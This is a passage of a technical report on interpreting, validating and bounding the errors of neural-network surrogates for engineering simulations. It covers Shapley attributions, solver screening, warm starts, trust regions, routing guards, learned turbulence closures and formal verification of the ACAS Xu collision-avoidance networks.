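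Such a match is encouraging, but it only shows that the network contains information about vorticity. The network might use that information wrongly or hardly at all. To find out, an engineer would have to alter the pattern and see how the prediction changes. Such matches, like learned dropout rates, are easy to overinterpret.

Another option is to make the network easier to interpret from the start. *Courant* (2026) describes a surrogate that ties its internal features to places on the geometry and, in its last stage, sums separate contributions to produce the predicted field. The paper argues that engineers do not need complete transparency, only an internal organisation clear enough for diagnosis, validation and comparison with established methods such as finite elements. This standard seems sensible, since an engineer who sees a wrong pressure peak could at least find out which contribution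 produced it.

### Replacing the network with a formula or a tree

An engineer can also fit something simple to the network's predictions and read that instead. For the bumper, the best straight-line formula is

$$f(a,b) \approx 181.25 - 22.5a - 12.5b$$

which is never more than 1.25 mm from the surrogate. Anyone can see from it that thicker parts always reduce intrusion and that the beam matters more. A decision tree gives rules instead, such as "if the beam and the boxes are both in the thicker half of their ranges, predict 155 mm". With one rule for each of the four combinations, the tree is off by up to almost 10 mm.

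The bumper is easy to approximate with a short formula because its response is nearly linear. When a crash switches from one folding pattern to another, such a formula would smooth over the switch, which may be what the engineer most needs to know about. Palar and colleagues warn that a simple approximation can misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model. If the formula is accurate enough for the decision, the engineer may not need the network.

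Logical explanations are stricter. They identify the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a result, whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose the limit on intrusion is 165 mm. With a thick beam, the surrogate's prediction stays between 145 and 160 mm for any thickness of the boxes, so the thick beam alone guarantees a pass. Thick boxes alone don't guarantee one, because the prediction can still reach 170 mm. Palar and colleagues consider this kind of explanation well suited to certification, but finding such sets is computationally hard for many types of model. The guarantee also covers only the surrogate's prediction, so the real bumper could still fail.

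### An explanation that exposed weak models

The clearest experiment on whether explanations can expose a weak model comes from wind energy, where operators increasingly use machine learning to predict a turbine's power from the weather. Letzgus and Müller (2023), in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, examined such models for four 2 MW turbines at one site. Their data were measurements rather than solver results, with about 50,000 ten-minute records per turbine. They trained the models on one year of data and tested them on another. The inputs were wind speed, air density and turbulence intensity (how much the wind speed fluctuates).

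For comparison, they built a simple physical model from the manufacturer's power curve, with standard corrections for density and turbulence. The power in the wind is proportional to the air density and to the cube of the wind speed, so air 10% thinner than average reduces the power as much as a wind $1 - 0.9^{1/3} \approx 3.5\%$ slower. They then computed Shapley values for the physical model and each trained model on the same records, and measured how closely the two sets correlated. A trained model that predicted more power in thinner air would correlate poorly with the physical model on density, even if its test error were small. This could easily happen if, for instance, dense air came mostly in winter and the network used density as a sign of the season.

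The scores provided information that the test error did not. Models with more physically reasonable attributions generalised better to conditions outside their training data, and the scores were most useful when there was little training data. An earlier study, *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models* (2022), concluded that more complex models may have achieved their better test results by sacrificing physically reasonable behaviour. It compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. More plausible models were often only slightly less accurate on the test set.

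It is unclear how far this applies to a car body. A turbine model has three inputs and a good physical baseline, whereas nobody has a simple formula for the pressure on a wheel arch. But some surrogates have a baseline. Below stall, the lift coefficient of a thin aerofoil should rise by about 0.11 per degree of angle of attack, and it would be easy to check whether a network's attributions agree. Letzgus and Müller note that any departure from the physical model lowers the score, even one that corrects a known weakness of that model. They therefore use the score to reject models that clearly violate the physics and don't try to maximise it.

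### Explanations describe the surrogate

All of these methods analyse the surrogate's predictions, so they reflect the physics only as far as the surrogate reproduces it. Suppose the solver matches the first three rows of the bumper table but gives 160 mm for the thick beam with thick boxes, because the stiffer boxes make the beam buckle. The solver's Shapley values are then −15 mm for the beam and −5 mm for the boxes. The surrogate's value of −12.5 mm for the boxes correctly describes the surrogate, but an engineer who relied on it would expect 2.5 times the benefit that the solver predicts.

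For two inputs, the engineer can check the explanation in an hour with four solver runs of fifteen minutes each. With 20 inputs, a full check is impossible, but changing one input at a time takes only 21 runs and would catch gross errors. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) includes such comparisons between explanations and simulator behaviour in its workflow, which it demonstrates on a simulated hybrid-electric aircraft. Palar and colleagues also insist that explanation does not replace validation or uncertainty analysis, because only those measure how large the errors are.

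Explanations have their own errors, from two sources. One is evaluating only a sample of the combinations, and more computing reduces this error. The other, which Palar and colleagues regard as more important, is that many different networks fit limited training data about equally well, and their explanations can differ. An engineer can measure this variation by computing the Shapley values for every member of an ensemble. If the crash boxes' share is between −11 and −14 mm in all five networks, the explanation is at least stable. But it can still be wrong, because networks that share a mistake will usually share the explanation too.

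### Two inputs that vary together

Attributions become ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Palar and colleagues say this rarely matters in design studies, where engineers choose the inputs and can spread them evenly. It matters in reliability analysis, for example when two strength properties of a steel vary together from batch to batch. It would also matter for a surrogate trained on existing cars, because wide cars tend to be tall.

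Let $w$ and $h$ be a car's width and height, each measured in standard deviations above the average, with a correlation of 0.9. Consider two surrogates for the drag coefficient:

$$f_A = 0.300 + 0.010\,w \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.300 + 0.005\,w + 0.005\,h$$

For a car with $w = h = 1$, both predict 0.310, which is 0.010 above the average. To split this 0.010 between width and height, the engineer needs the prediction when only the height is known, and there are two defensible ways to get it. One is to vary the width as if it were independent of the height. The average width is then 0, and surrogate A gives 0.300. The other is to take account of the correlation. Cars with $h = 1$ have an average width of 0.9, so surrogate A gives 0.309 and the height gets

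$$\phi_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.309 - 0.300) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.310 - 0.310) = 0.0045$$

| Surrogate | Treatment of the correlation | Width's share | Height's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ignored | 0.0100 | 0 |
| A | Included | 0.0055 | 0.0045 |
| B | Either | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Including the correlation assigns 45% of the effect to height, which surrogate A does not use. This is reasonable if the engineer wants to know how much they can infer about predicted drag from a car's height, but misleading if they want to know how the prediction would change if they made the car lower. Ignoring the correlation answers the second question, but it requires evaluating the surrogate on combinations such as very wide, very low cars, for which it may have had no training data.

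The table also shows why accuracy cannot establish which surrogate is right. On cars like those in the training set, A and B typically differ by $0.005\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.0022$, or 0.7% of the drag. This is about the average error of a good surrogate, so a test set of ordinary cars might barely distinguish them. For a wide, low sports car with $w = 2$ and $h = -1$, however, A predicts 0.320 and B predicts 0.305. Explanations are useful here because different attributions from two accurate surrogates are a sign that the data do not determine the answer for unusual cars.

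### Is tested reliability enough?

Many engineers would ask why opacity matters if the surrogate is accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for this attitude in 2001, in a paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) summarise his argument in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil Flow*. Statisticians had traditionally preferred interpretable models, even when these were not accurate enough, and Breiman argued that the goal of modelling is accurate prediction.

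The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a related position for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. In their view, people are justified in trusting a simulation if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this includes verification and validation, the method's track record and expert judgement, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the calculation. No one can follow a solver's calculation either, since one race car simulation takes thousands of core-hours.

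Kirsch and colleagues apply this attitude in their own study, where a small network predicts the lift and drag of an aerofoil from the angle of attack and the Reynolds number (which expresses the combined effect of speed, size and viscosity). They treat the network as one more source of uncertainty and add a term for it to ASME's validation formula. In the earlier panel example, 1.5 mm of surrogate uncertainty would raise the combined figure from 2.5 mm to $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2 + 0.4^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.9$ mm. They also compare the network with wind tunnel data at a Reynolds number for which they had run no simulations. None of this requires knowing what the weights mean. Their estimate of the new term is weak, however, because they take it from the scatter between 100 runs of the network, which leaves out any error that all the runs share.

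On the other side, Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that test results alone can never establish the reliability of a network or any other model. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of data but give different predictions for the next case, so every error estimate depends on assumptions. The important question is whether people can list and examine those assumptions.

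People can largely review the assumptions behind a solver's results. Its billions of operations follow from a few equations, some material constants and a turbulence model. Scorzato responds to the point that solvers are also opaque by arguing that people need to understand these causes, not each step of the arithmetic. The constants must also agree with evidence from elsewhere. The viscosity of air is the same for a car and an aeroplane, so a solver that needed a different value for each would be suspect. There is no such check on a network's weights. Because researchers don't know which details of training affect the result, Scorzato counts all the initial weights and the training data among a network's assumptions. Nobody could review such a list for the car surrogate, which has 12.5 million parameters.

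The difference also affects error estimates. An engineer who doubts a turbulence model can repeat the run with the two or three main alternatives and see how much the drag changes, because specialists broadly agree on which alternatives are worth considering. Scorzato points out that networks have no comparable agreed set, so it is difficult even to define what an error band should cover. The members of an ensemble are alternatives of a kind, but only those that the same training recipe happened to produce.

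Supporters of testing can fairly reply that Scorzato's argument about finite data is strongest in science, where new data can take decades to collect. An engineer with a solver can produce fresh test cases on demand. If the surrogate passes 300 independent cases, the 1% bound on its failure rate holds regardless of how the network works internally. Its sensitivity to the details of training doesn't matter either, as long as the developer freezes the weights before the test. Solvers are also more complicated than Scorzato's account suggests. A commercial code contains many numerical settings and special treatments near walls, and few of its users could list them all.

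But the bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and a list of assumptions is most valuable for the others. An engineer who moves a solver from saloons to estates can check that its assumptions still hold, but can only test a network again. Which side has the better argument therefore depends on the use. In the fuel tank analysis, the rule prescribes how to draw the flights, the solver can supply as many test cases as the budget allows, and a reviewer could reasonably accept a black box that passes. When an optimiser proposes a car unlike any in the data, a good test record on ordinary cars is weak evidence, and Scorzato's objection is hard to answer.

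Scorzato agrees that a network's reliability matters much less when someone checks its outputs independently, as in screening. Scorzato also suggests using networks to discover features for simpler models. These features would have to be measurable quantities, so that the final model no longer needs the network.

Explanations do not fully resolve the disagreement between the two sides. Shapley values explain one prediction at a time, while reliability concerns every prediction the model might make, so they do not provide a list of assumptions. The wind turbine study suggests a more modest use for them, as an additional test that can reveal a bad model before it is used in unfamiliar conditions. Even someone who cares only about reliability has good reason to run that test.

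### What EASA means by explainability

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The agency expects the definition to change as research progresses. It distinguishes the needs of operators from those of developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operators need enough information to anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its actions. The other groups need much more detail, including causal links between the model's inputs and outputs, the limits of the model, and errors in particular parts of the input range.

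By this definition, an explanation has to be faithful to the model but does not have to describe a physical mechanism, so a sound Shapley analysis of a crash surrogate could count. The requirement that it be "reliable" is more demanding. An attribution that changes each time the developer retrains the network would be hard to defend. So would one that changes with the treatment of correlated inputs, unless the applicant explains the choice of treatment. Ignoring the correlation is appropriate for finding causal links within the model, because surrogate A's prediction does not change with height.

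The assumptions that EASA wants people to know about are harder to supply. If Scorzato is right, nobody can list all of a network's assumptions. An applicant could still document the ones that engineers can act on, such as the solver and mesh used to generate the training data, the range of shapes and the flow conditions.

EASA does not require full understanding of a system for approval. Its four-part framework includes safety risk mitigation because applicants may not always be able to understand the black box well enough to meet the other objectives, and may then have to address the remaining risk by other means.

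## How can a validated solver guard against surrogate errors?

The obvious way to deal with a surrogate's remaining risk is to use the solver that produced its training data. Engineers can combine the two in several ways, and they have to prove more about the network when it supplies more of the final answer. Like the uncertainty estimates, these combinations address only the gap $S - f$, so the solver still needs its usual validation.

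### Screening with the surrogate, confirming with the solver

Screening is the safest arrangement, as long as the solver confirms the final designs. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, measured what this saves in a search for a low-drag aerofoil at transonic speeds, just below the speed of sound. The search began with 64 designs and proposed 32 new ones in each of 50 generations. The solver ran only on the four that the surrogate ranked highest in each generation, so it handled $64 + 4 \times 50 = 264$ designs instead of 1,664. The search took 0.82 hours, against 14.12 hours with the conventional solver alone. (Part of this 17-fold gain comes from warm starts, which the next subsection explains.)

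The solver can identify designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. In the same study, searches that relied on the surrogate alone ended with aerofoils whose drag was 14 counts higher than when the solver corrected every candidate (a count is 0.0001 in drag coefficient). With the four-design screen, drag was only 2.7 counts higher. The solver also showed that one candidate violated a limit. Its pitching moment coefficient had to be at least −0.092, and the surrogate predicted −0.09181, but the solver gave −0.09226. On a second task, an aerofoil for a Mars drone, the surrogate was so far outside its training data that it predicted negative drag for one candidate.

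Screening can't catch a good design that the surrogate underrates. Suppose the best of 32 candidates has a drag of 150 counts but the surrogate predicts 158, while four others with 153 to 156 counts get predictions of 151 to 155. The engineer runs those four, finds that the predictions were about right, and never learns that a better candidate existed. Lei and colleagues could measure their 2.7 counts only because they also ran the more compute-intensive version of the search.

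An engineer who can't run the solver on every rejected design could run it on a random sample of them. If none of 59 sampled designs beats the chosen one, then with 95% confidence no more than 5% of the rejects do, by the same arithmetic as for a clean test set. Lei and colleagues' search rejected 1,400 designs, so even with that result, up to 70 of them could still be better.

This kind of mistake makes the product slightly worse but not less safe, because every number in the certification file still comes from the solver. EASA's exemption for independently verified tools describes this situation. Using the surrogate to screen load cases is different, because it may discard the case that breaks the panel.

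### Giving the solver a better starting guess

A steady flow solver starts from a guess, usually uniform flow, and stops when the residual, the remaining imbalance in the cells, is tiny. In a warm start, the surrogate supplies the guess and the solver continues from there until the residual is tiny.

Computing a square root works in much the same way. One can solve $x^2 = 2$ by repeatedly replacing $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$. It takes nine steps to get within 0.00001 of 1.41421 when starting from 100, and two when starting from 1.4. Both runs reach the same tolerance, so a poor guess only makes the calculation take longer.

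Lei and colleagues tried this on shapes produced by an optimiser. Of the aerofoils, 99.6% were further from their nearest training shape than 99% of the training shapes are from their own nearest neighbours. The 95th-percentile drag error was 47 counts for the surrogate alone and 0.024 counts after the solver had finished. The median solver time fell by a factor of 5.8 on 200 aerofoil cases and from 472 to 89 seconds on 60 three-dimensional wings. Within a limit of 12 seconds per case, 96.75% of 16,399 aerofoil cases converged. The residual identifies the others, so nobody would mistake them for finished results.

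Engineers at Turkish Aerospace got smaller gains on larger problems. In *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*, Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit (2026) report that learned starts cut iterations by a factor of two to four on wings and whole aircraft. The usual way to save time is to restart from the solution at the nearest flight condition already computed. On 95 cases of NASA's Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape, this gave an average speed-up of 1.34 but was slower than starting from uniform flow in 44 cases. The learned starts averaged 2.34 and were never slower.

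They also counted the cost of making the surrogate. If that cost is $B$, and a case costs $c_{\text{cold}}$ from uniform flow and $c_{\text{warm}}$ from the learned start, the investment pays off after

$$K^* = \frac{B}{c_{\text{cold}} - c_{\text{warm}}}$$

cases. By training on coarse meshes and using the network on fine ones, they got $K^*$ down to about four for the wings and eleven for the airliner. The overall speed-up, training included, was 2.1 and 2.3. That is modest beside the thousandfold figures for surrogates on their own, but a warm start discards no design and the solver has computed every result.

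The exception is when the equations have more than one solution, because the start can then affect which one the solver reaches. For $x^2 = 2$, a start at −1.4 leads to −1.41421, which has just as small a residual as the positive solution. The flow equations with a turbulence model can also have several steady solutions, particularly near the point where the air begins to separate from the wing. At two conditions on the Common Research Model, one of them Mach 0.81 and an angle of attack of 4°, the learned starts led to less lift and more separation where the wing meets the body than the uniform start did. On a different aircraft shape, one run stayed close to the expected lift for a while and then drifted away from it.

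A low residual does not show which state is right, because each can satisfy the equations. Restarts from neighbouring conditions also led to similar low-lift states, so the problem is not specific to the network. The solution from the uniform start is not necessarily right either. Zafar and colleagues say that the competing states need independent validation. Near stall, an engineer should probably run the solver from two different starts and treat any disagreement as a reason for a wind tunnel test.

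The evidence for certification must therefore still come from validating the solver. If the manufacturer validated it from uniform initial conditions, though, the results near stall don't automatically apply when it starts from conditions predicted by a surrogate.

### Trust regions

Engineers can also warm-start a whole design search by using the surrogate's best design as the starting point for an optimisation with the full model. In *Active Learning Enhanced Surrogate Modeling of Jet Engines in JuliaSim*, Abdelrehim, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate of a jet engine for this purpose. For each of its four outputs, more than 98% of test predictions were within 0.1% of the simulation. Most of the larger errors were at the edge of the flight envelope, particularly at the Mach number limits, which is a problem because optimisers often end up at an edge.

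Trust-region optimisation goes further and checks the surrogate at every step of the search. The optimiser may use the surrogate only within a set distance of the current design, the trust region. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) lays out the loop: find a design in the region that the surrogate rates as better, evaluate it with the full model, and compare the two improvements. If $x$ is the current design, $x'$ the proposed one, and the aim is to reduce drag, the ratio is

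$$\rho = \frac{S(x) - S(x')}{f(x) - f(x')}$$

The numerator is the actual improvement and the denominator the predicted one. *BUP-TR* (2026) gives the standard rule, which uses two thresholds for $\rho$ and two factors for changing the size of the region. With typical values, it works like this:

- If $\rho$ is below 0.25, reject the step and halve the region.
- If $\rho$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, accept the step and leave the region as it is.
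- If $\rho$ is above 0.75, accept the step and double the region.

Suppose the current car has a drag coefficient of 0.300, and the optimiser may move the boot lid by up to 10 mm. The surrogate predicts 0.290 for a lid 10 mm higher, but the solver gives 0.298. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is $\rho = 0.002/0.010 = 0.2$, so the engineer rejects the step and cuts the region to 5 mm. The engineer adds this run to the surrogate's data, and the optimiser then proposes a lid 5 mm higher than the current one, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.296. The solver gives 0.2965. Now $\rho = 0.0035/0.0040 \approx 0.88$, so the engineer adopts the 5 mm change as the current design and widens the region back to 10 mm.

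With this check, the search can't build on an improvement that doesn't exist. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good cars, the optimiser would propose the one with a predicted drag of 0.290, the solver would return 0.300, and the engineer would reject the car. This protection comes from the check rather than the region. *Adaptive Reduced-Basis Trust-Region Methods for Defect Identification in Elastic Materials* (2026) points out that staying inside the region doesn't by itself guarantee any improvement in the full model.

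*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) tested whether three easily computed geometric indicators, such as the overlap between successive sets of training data, could identify cases similar enough to the surrogate's training data to skip the solver run. Over 3,202 iterations, none of them predicted whether a proposed step would pass.

A search confined to a trust region may settle on a car that is better than similar designs but worse than others outside the region. The search can also get stuck. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) warns that its basic algorithm may reject proposals indefinitely. The paper pairs the learned model with a reduced-basis model, a compressed version of the solver that provides both the training data and the certification.

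The evidence for every accepted design again comes from the solver. The claim that no nearby design is better depends partly on the surrogate, but a safety case rarely needs that claim. The main drawback is that each step has to wait for the previous solver run, whereas in screening, all candidates can go to the solver at once.

### Sending doubtful cases to the solver

A guard determines case by case whether to accept the surrogate's prediction or run the solver, so some of the accepted numbers come from the network alone.

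*SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) presents a guard, built with the aircraft maker Bombardier, for neural networks that predict three properties of an aircraft from 15 design variables, such as the wing's aspect ratio and the engine's thrust. Simulation results usually vary smoothly with the design, so a prediction that jumps when the inputs change slightly is suspect. For each design, the guard makes small random changes to the inputs and records how much the output and its slopes vary. A classifier then compares this record with those of held-back designs on which the network had unusually large errors.

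They tested the guard on 1,960 designs:

| Predicted property | Designs with large errors | Share of these that the guard caught | Share of alarms that were justified | Average error, before → after | Speed-up with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 3.2% → 1.7% | 68 |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 8.0% → 4.4% | 14 |
| Runway length needed | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 3.6% → 3.2% | 94 |

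On average, the guard cut the error by 35% and left a speed-up of 58. (The paper's table lists a speed-up of 14 for runway length, but its run times and average both imply 94.) A Gaussian process tried for comparison gave standard deviations that were no larger on the designs it got badly wrong than on the others. As in the car and crash tests, stated uncertainty did not reliably identify the bad cases.

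The guard's reliability is harder to establish than the table suggests. The surrogate made large errors on 1.2% of the 1,960 designs, or about 23, and the guard caught 21 of them. At 95% confidence, the guard could still miss a quarter of such designs. The test designs also came from the same kind of even sampling as the training designs, whereas an optimiser would search for designs that the surrogate overrates and return those that got past the guard. In interviews, two senior Bombardier engineers worried that an automated search passes one best design on to managers and other teams, so the loss from a bad prediction could go unnoticed for a long time.

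A guard can also aim to prevent wrong decisions rather than large errors. Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, consider a quantity with a fixed limit, such as a maximum drag, and send a case to the solver only if its conformal interval contains the limit. The surrogate can then cause a wrong decision only when the true value is outside the interval, so with 90% intervals this happens in at most 10% of cases on average. In practice the rate is far lower, because a true value outside the interval can still be on the same side of the limit as the interval.

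They also trained the network to make its intervals narrow near the limit, where the width matters most. The share of cases sent to the solver compares as follows with ordinary conformal intervals:

| Dataset | Sent to the solver, ordinary intervals | Sent to the solver, intervals shaped to the limit | Wrong decisions that slipped through, shaped intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoils | 19.8% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
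| Simplified car-like blocks | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.4% |
| Cars | 46.4% | 34.7% | 0.6% |

The guarantee holds under the same conditions as any conformal interval. The share of cases sent to the solver also depends on where the limit is. With a limit that 95% of the training aerofoils met, only 3.1% of cases went to the solver, because few were close to the limit. An optimiser that minimises weight tends to push designs up to a stress limit, so a real search could send many more cases to the solver.

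The applicant now needs evidence about the network, because no solver result exists for the cases that the guard accepts. That evidence has to show how often the guard fails on the kind of case that occurs in use. EASA's wording on tools would probably require the surrogate and its guard to be qualified together.

### What the solver runs cost

Let the solver take time $T$ per case, and let the surrogate be $s$ times faster. The surrogate runs on all $N$ cases and the solver on a fraction $f$ of them. The total time is $NT/s + fNT$, compared with $NT$ for the solver alone, so

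$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1/s + f}$$

If a surrogate is 10,000 times faster than the solver and 10% of cases go back to the solver, the overall speed-up is $1/(0.0001 + 0.1) \approx 10$. A surrogate only 100 times faster gives 9.1, so making the network faster helps little. Halving the share of cases sent back nearly doubles the speed-up.

The share of cases sent back to the solver limits the speed-up. Bombardier's network for take-off weight was 13 million times faster than the simulation it replaced, but the guard sent back about 1.5% of the designs, which cut the speed-up to 68 times. In Tan and colleagues' study, the shares sent back allow a speed-up of at most about 14 times for the aerofoils and 3 times for the cars. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), whose guard uses the network's own prediction of its error, sends back a quarter of cases by default, which limits the speed-up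 to 4 times.

The training runs also take time. If there are $n$ of them, the speed-up is $N/(n + N/s + fN)$. With $n = 400$, $s = 10{,}000$ and $f = 0.1$, the speed-up is $10{,}000/1{,}401 \approx 7$ for the 10,000 flights of the fuel tank analysis, but only 1.1 for a study of 500 designs. Below about 444 designs, using the surrogate takes longer than running the solver on every design.

A tenfold speed-up is still well worth having if solver runs delay the work, since it would cut ten weeks of computing to one. It is also worthwhile if the office would otherwise simulate fewer cases than the decision warrants. For a few dozen designs, it makes sense only if the office can reuse the network on later projects.

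Combining arrangements increases the speed-up. If warm starts make each solver run $w$ times faster, the formula becomes $1/(1/s + f/w)$, and with $w = 5$ the tenfold speed-up rises to almost 50. Real projects gain less because work outside the solver takes up a larger share of the time. In Lei and colleagues' aerofoil search, warm starts alone gave a speed-up of 6.7. Screening then cut the number of designs run through the solver by a factor of 6.3, but made the search only a further 2.6 times faster. The predictions and the rest of the search probably took up much of the remaining time.

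### A network inside the solver

The solution depends most on the network when the network replaces one term inside the solver. That term is usually the turbulence model, or closure, and the aim is to improve accuracy rather than speed. The solver still balances mass and momentum in every cell, which prevents the kind of impossible flow that a standalone surrogate can produce. But if the network supplies the wrong turbulent stresses, the solver will converge to the wrong flow, and neither a small residual nor a finer mesh will reveal the error.

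Learned closures vary widely in accuracy on new kinds of flow. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) describes a closure trained on flow through a duct and then applied to flow over a row of hills, where the air separates and reattaches. It cut the error of the standard closure by a factor of 4.6, while other learned closures with the same training were 10 to 100 times worse than the standard one. The successful network only adjusts coefficients within a formula derived from physics, which presumably limits the size of its errors.

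*Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning* (2025) trained one model on nine flows and tested it on 27 others. The model's results were comparable to or better than the standard model's on all 27, but it improved little on complex three-dimensional flows and still misplaced the separation point in a diffuser. More generally, *oRANS* (2025) attributes poor results on new flows to limited training data, which lets closures overfit the flows used to calibrate them.

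A learned term can also destabilize the solver. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models* (2026) notes that small changes in a learned formula can cause large changes in the stresses, so keeping the solver stable takes work. The problem is worse in time-dependent simulations, because each output of the network affects its next input.

In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) used neural networks to replace part of a simulation of a collapsing star, the calculation of how neutrinos exchange energy with matter. This physics routine takes the most computation per call, but it accounted for only 16.9% of the run time that determines the simulation's speed. Even an instantaneous network could therefore speed up the whole simulation by at most $1/(1 - 0.169) \approx 1.2$ times. With one network that was 5.8 times faster per call than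 the original routine, the simulation took 0.296 seconds per time step, compared with 0.318 for the original.

They then added a guard that sent unfamiliar cells back to the original routine. Let $r$ be the cost of the network and $g$ the cost of the guard, both as fractions of the cost of the original routine. The guard saves time only if the share of cells it sends back is below

$$d = \frac{1 - g - r}{1 - r} = \frac{1 - 0.39 - 0.17}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.53$$

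The actual share was typically 97%, because the network's small errors had carried the simulation far from the training data. The guarded simulation was 4% to 6% slower than the original. It didn't crash, but after 6,000 steps the density was 19.9% too low.

Testing the network on its own gave little warning of failures in the simulation. Among 14 networks, accuracy on held-out data did not predict how long the simulation would run before failing, after accounting for the type of network. In another test, the same network with identical weights ran in two implementations that agreed to about 15 digits per call. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other stopped at step 293. A manufacturer that changed only the software library around such a network might have to repeat its tests.

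One proposed remedy is to alternate between the network and the solver, with the network taking several time steps and the solver then taking a few to correct the drift. According to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), it is an open question when such a scheme can provably limit the long-run error. Thümmler and Kuroda tried a solver step after every 50 network steps, and the simulation crashed at about the same point as before. They estimate that the solver would have to run about every third step, which would use up the time saved.

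The developer of a learned closure must supply all the evidence that it is accurate. The network is part of the solver, so there is no separate solver result to compare it against. The evidence has to come from experiments or much more detailed simulations, one type of flow at a time. The field had no common test until March 2026, when *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced one with three test flows: a duct, a row of hills, and a wall-mounted hump that NASA has studied. All three are simpler than the flow around a car or an aircraft.

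## Can a network's errors be bounded by proof?

Solver runs and guards deal with one case at a time, and a test set only samples the possible cases. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, including designs that nobody has simulated. Formal verification uses computation to prove that a program always has a stated property. For a network, the engineer specifies a range for each input and a limit on the output. The verifier then tries either to prove that no combination of inputs within those ranges pushes the output past the limit or to find one that does.

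### How one calculation covers a whole box

The most exact verifiers work on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Take a toy network with one input and two such units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the network's output must stay below 1.5. The output is the sum of two units, each between 0 and 1, so it must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which no single $x$ can cause. The verifier therefore splits the range of $x$ in half. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0, so the total is at most 1. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0, and the total is again at most 1. These two short calculations prove the limit for every $x$ in the range.

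Each split settles whether one unit is on or off, and a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, however, they often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the bounds settled all the rest.

### The collision avoidance networks

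The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The original design looks up its advice in a table that scores five options for each situation: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right, either weakly (1.5° per second) or strongly (3° per second). The system advises the option with the lowest score. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so developers trained networks to reproduce it.

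Seven inputs describe each situation, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. The developers limited two of them, the previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost, to a few fixed values and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and all 45 fit in less than 3 MB. They are surrogates that copy a table instead of a solver.

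Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
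| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

Checking the first property alone took about four and a half days of computing. The last refutation included an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The team decided that the 35 refutations were harmless because they came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, which was acceptable. An engineer therefore has to decide whether a refuted property reflects a fault in the network or a requirement that was worded too strictly.

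None of these properties states that a network agrees with the table everywhere.

### Proving agreement with a reference

A table is a convenient reference because it is finite. A developer can divide the input space into cells where the table's advice is constant, then use a verifier to check whether the network's advice is also constant in each cell. Where it is, comparing the two at a single point shows whether they agree throughout the cell.

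*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a talk from Airbus, reports checks on whether ACAS Xu advice is stable within each of 304,000 boxes. For one set of networks, a method that only computes bounds proved stability in 74% of the boxes in 15 minutes, while an exact method took 198 hours. The exact method took nine hours for another set, so how a network is trained can greatly affect how easy it is to verify.

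Some cells will fail, because compressing the table into networks loses information. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design, called a Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the data correct. Roughly, the aircraft carries the networks plus the table's own values wherever the networks can't be trusted. If 5% of the table had to be kept, it would add about 100 MB to the networks' 3 MB. That would still be a twentyfold saving, and the advice would match the table everywhere.

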